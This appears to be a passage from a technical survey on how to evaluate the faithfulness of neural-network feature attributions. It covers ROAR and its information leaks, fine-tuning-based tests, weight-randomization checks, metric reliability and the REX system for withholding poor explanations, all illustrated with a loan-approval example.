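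The main objection is that ROAR scores an explanation using retrained networks instead of the network being explained. Suppose the bank's network uses the number of late payments over 12 months and ignores the number over 24 months, which is nearly the same for most applicants. An explanation that names the 12-month count is correct. If the bank deletes that column and retrains, the new network will use the 24-month count and predict almost as well, so the correct explanation will score poorly. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR indicates which features matter in the dataset more than which features matter to the model. Dembinsky and colleagues add that it measures how informative a method's chosen features are on average and doesn't assess any single explanation.

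Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model changes, but reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network as well. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless or redundant, and testing several levels of removal can help to tell which. This argument supports good results much better than bad ones, which include their most striking finding, that popular methods do worse than random.

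*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still considers ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it explicitly controls for unfamiliar inputs, but notes that it has been used only at small scale because retraining takes so much computation.

### Clues that removal leaves behind

Retraining also lets the new network learn from which pixels were removed. If an explanation of a handwritten 7 marks exactly the strokes of the 7, deleting them leaves a hole in the shape of a 7, and the new network can recognize the digit from the hole. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warned that the positions of missing pixels give the retrained model extra cues. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), Rong and colleagues later designed a test called ROAD that fills in the missing pixels instead of retraining.

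Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, found that negative attributions cause another leak. Suppose that 90 of 100 tiger photographs and 20 of 100 cat photographs show stripes. Stripes count for "tiger" and against "cat", so they get high attributions in the tiger photographs and negative ones in the cat photographs. ROAR deletes the highest attributions first, so it removes the stripes from the tigers and leaves them on the cats. Before the deletion, 18% of striped animals were cats, and afterwards all of them are. The retrained network can use this to classify the altered photographs accurately, so ROAR gives the explanations a poor score even if they were right.

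As a remedy, they keep the highest-ranked pixels, delete the rest and measure how well a network can still perform. They also replace retraining with brief further training of the original network. The fastest version adjusts only the last layer, which takes about a hundredth of the time and leaves most of the explained model unchanged. With 90% of the pixels removed, ROAR again placed all three gradient methods they tested below random. The tests that kept the top pixels consistently ranked integrated gradients first on three small image datasets.

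Cai and colleagues count this in favour of their tests because theory led them to expect integrated gradients to win. But if people trust a test because it confirms the theory, the test can't also be independent evidence for the theory. On the transformer SwinT, integrated gradients did about as badly as random in the new tests, and this time Cai and colleagues looked for the fault in the method. They may be right in both cases. They prove that the leak in ROAR exists under mild conditions, and for SwinT they suggest that interacting features can cancel out. For example, integrated gradients gives both features of (x₁ − x₂)² an attribution of zero at the point (1, 1), although changing either one alone would change the output. They don't show that this happened in SwinT.

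Retraining tests also give better scores to deletions of a particular shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of deleting pixels at random from bird photographs, neither of which uses information about a model. The table, from the 2026 version of the paper, shows the accuracy of the retrained networks.

| Share of pixels removed | Scattered at random | One random rectangle |
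|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 30% | 73% | 44% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 70% | 68% | 17% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

The random rectangle scores as an excellent explanation under ROAR. Because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, a network can predict scattered missing pixels from those around them, but not the contents of a large hole. Hooker and colleagues observed that their two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image. The two methods may therefore have succeeded partly because the pixels they removed were close together, and a random rectangle would have been a harder baseline to beat than random pixels.

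Song and colleagues then blurred the maps that real methods produced. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported an early sign of this, when smoothing its own maps brought their ROAR result level with that of two smoother methods. Blurring could genuinely improve a map, since averaging reduces noise and may make the right region stand out. But that can't explain why the rectangles succeeded, because they have no correct region to recover.

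### Preparing the model for missing features

Another approach, used in *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024), is to train the network a little further on inputs with random parts missing, so that inputs with missing features resemble its training data when explanations are tested. Because the missing parts don't depend on any explanation, they can't reveal the class, and the same adjusted network can be used to test every explanation method.

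The test then removes no more than the network was trained to handle. Suppose an image has 1,000 patches and the network was trained with up to 100 missing. If an explanation includes 400 patches, the test removes a random 100 of them, repeats this with other random choices, and records how often the prediction stays the same. It can also remove 100 of the 600 patches outside the explanation, which should affect the prediction less.

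The adjusted network still differs somewhat from the original. After training on images with missing patches, it may rely on several parts of an image where it used to rely on one. Adjusting the network changes it less than training from scratch would, and the change affects all the explanation methods equally, but an auditor would have to check that the adjusted network still makes the same decisions.

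*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examines the network's internal features without changing the network. As the test restores parts of an image, the score for the original class may recover through internal features other than those that produced the original prediction. The paper therefore checks whether the recovered score still depends on the original features. This check addresses a weakness of any test that uses only outputs, but it requires access to the network's internals.

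### Substitutes for a known right answer

Explanations have no known reference to check them against, unlike thermometers, which can be checked against the freezing point of water. As Hooker and colleagues put it, if we knew what was important to the model, we would not need to estimate it. Researchers have tried to get around this in several ways.

One way to validate an explanation metric is to test it on a case where the right explanation is known. Hooker and colleagues made a dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model to it. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the informative features had been removed first. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 uninformative features were gone. They concluded that measuring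 accuracy after retraining evaluates the order correctly.

The verdict is correct about the data but not about the model. In their formula, all 16 features share a large source of noise, so a linear model can use the 12 "uninformative" features to subtract that noise from the other four. Similarly, a bank's model might find an applicant's wages by subtracting transfers between her own accounts from her total deposits. The transfers alone don't help predict whether she will repay, but without them the model's estimate of her wages would be wrong. Removing the 12 features damages the original model because it uses them, so a faithful explanation should mention them.

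Moustafa's *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* provides 11 datasets, each with 10,000 cases and 48 features, and records which features determined each case's label. Moustafa tested the paper's score for explanations by adding deliberate errors to the correct answers, and the score fell as the errors grew. But a model trained on these data may ignore a feature that determined the label, or use another in its place, and an explanation that accurately reported this would score lower. We can be certain of the correct explanation only when we also know how the model works, as with a formula written by hand. Methods that succeed on such formulas may still fail on a network with millions of weights.

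Another substitute is to scramble the model's weights and see whether the explanation changes, as it should if it depends on the model. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check and found that saliency methods can be insensitive to a network's weights, as Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) recount in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. An edge filter would fail the check completely because its output depends only on the image.

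The lender's formula illustrates the check and its limits. For the applicant with two late payments and a debt ratio of 0.5, weight times input gives −0.10 for late payments and −0.20 for debts. If an analyst swaps the two weights, the method gives −0.80 and −0.025. Its numbers change, so it passes. The analyst can also use the two pairs of numbers to test a metric. Infidelity with single removals, computed on the original formula, should be lower for the first pair than for the second, and it is, at 0 compared with 0.26. However, a faulty method that always reports the two numbers the wrong way round would also pass. It would give −0.20 and −0.10 before the swap and −0.025 and −0.80 after it, naming the wrong principal reason both times. The check needs no known answer, so it works on any network whose weights someone can change. It can expose methods that ignore the model, but passing it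 doesn't show that a method describes the model correctly.

The remaining substitute is to test whether a metric scores informed explanations above random ones. Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random error to existing explanation methods, so they knew the correct order in advance. The usual removal metric sometimes scored completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer. Their own metric recovered the correct order consistently better than earlier metrics on images, text and time series. That order is correct only if the original explanations were good enough for random error to make them worse.

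Poolpol and colleagues compared explanation methods with a random baseline on breast scans, using a transformer that classified 57% of its 116 test scans correctly. They removed patches in the order each method gave and averaged the network's confidence as patches were removed, with a lower average counting as better.

| How the test removes a patch | Random order | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Paints it black | 0.355 | 0.346 |
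| Paints it white | 0.409 | 0.332 |
| Fills it with the scan's darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 |
| Stops the network from attending to it | 0.512 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the metric gave every method nearly the same score as random, probably because the black patches disrupted the network's output wherever they were. In the last row, the test removes the patch from the transformer's calculation instead of painting over it, and the gap between the methods and random is about 20 times as large. Poolpol and colleagues treat this as the most principled way to remove a patch. The gap supports their view only if the methods are better than random, which seems likely because the two best methods were the same in every row. Scoring them above random is only a minimum requirement, though, since a metric could do that and still rank them in the wrong order.

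### Whether a metric agrees with itself and with others

Psychologists face a similar problem with personality tests, because nobody can observe a trait like extraversion directly. They check whether a test gives consistent results when someone repeats it, and whether tests of the same trait rank people similarly. Shanklin and colleagues report that Tomsett and colleagues applied such reliability checks to saliency metrics in 2020 and found that the metrics don't measure the same notion of fidelity.

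An average can also hide inconsistency from one applicant to the next. Suppose a bank tests two explanation methods on 100 applicants. The first is better by 0.01 for 60 of them, and the second is better by 0.05 for the other 40. The second method has the better average, even though the first is more likely to do better on the next applicant's letter.

Later experiments also found rankings that depend on details of the test. Using ROAR, Cai and colleagues ranked integrated gradients first of three methods on one dataset and last on another. In the scan study, the two best methods tied when the test removed every patch, but one was ahead when the test stopped after the first 30%. The leading methods also explain a particular class, while some competing methods produce the same map for every class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the leading methods' maps over all classes to make the comparison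 fair, those methods lost most of their advantage. Not all of this variation is measurement error, since a method may really suit one network better than another, or may find the most important patches but order the rest poorly.

Consistent results don't prove that a metric works. Hooker and colleagues repeated their training five times and the results varied very little, so ROAR is reliable in the psychologists' sense. But it would still score a random rectangle higher than randomly scattered pixels every time.

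### Withholding poor explanations

A bank that can't fully trust any one metric might combine several with people's judgements and hold back any letter whose explanation looks poor. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) built a similar system, called REX, in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*. A second model estimates the quality of each explanation. If the estimate is too low, REX withholds both the prediction and the explanation and leaves the case to a person.

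To train this second model, someone has to label a set of explanations as good or poor. The model's inputs are each explanation's attributions and two automatic measurements, faithfulness and stability. Stability is low if the method could give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. People can also mark individual features whose attributions look wrong, and the system can use these marks to make extra training examples.

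Stradiotti and colleagues simulated the labels on five datasets. An explanation counted as poor if it was among the 10% least faithful or the 10% least stable, or if it broke rules about which features ought to matter. They scored REX by the probability that it rated a random good explanation above a random poor one, where guessing gives 0.5. REX scored between 0.67 and 0.99 and beat every alternative. But its inputs included faithfulness and stability, which also helped determine the labels, so REX was partly relearning the labeling rule from the same numbers the rule used. When prediction confidence was used to rate explanations, it scored only 0.24 on sleep recordings, which means the model's more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations.

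For a harder test with human raters, Stradiotti and colleagues recruited 175 people who knew football and kept the ratings of 149. Five people rated each of 1,050 explanations of a model that estimates the chance that a shot will score. An explanation counted as poor if its average rating was below 3 out of 5, and the researchers dropped those on which the raters disagreed too much. REX scored 0.64 and the next best method 0.53. Given one good and one poor explanation, REX would still put them in the wrong order about a third of the time.

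These ratings also measure how far the raters agreed with an explanation, not whether it was faithful, because the raters couldn't see what the model had done. Loan officers would probably give a poor rating to a true explanation that cited the font on an applicant's form, and a system trained on their ratings would learn to withhold it. The applicant would benefit, because a person would decide her case instead. But the bank would lose its best evidence that the network is faulty, unless someone read the withheld explanations.
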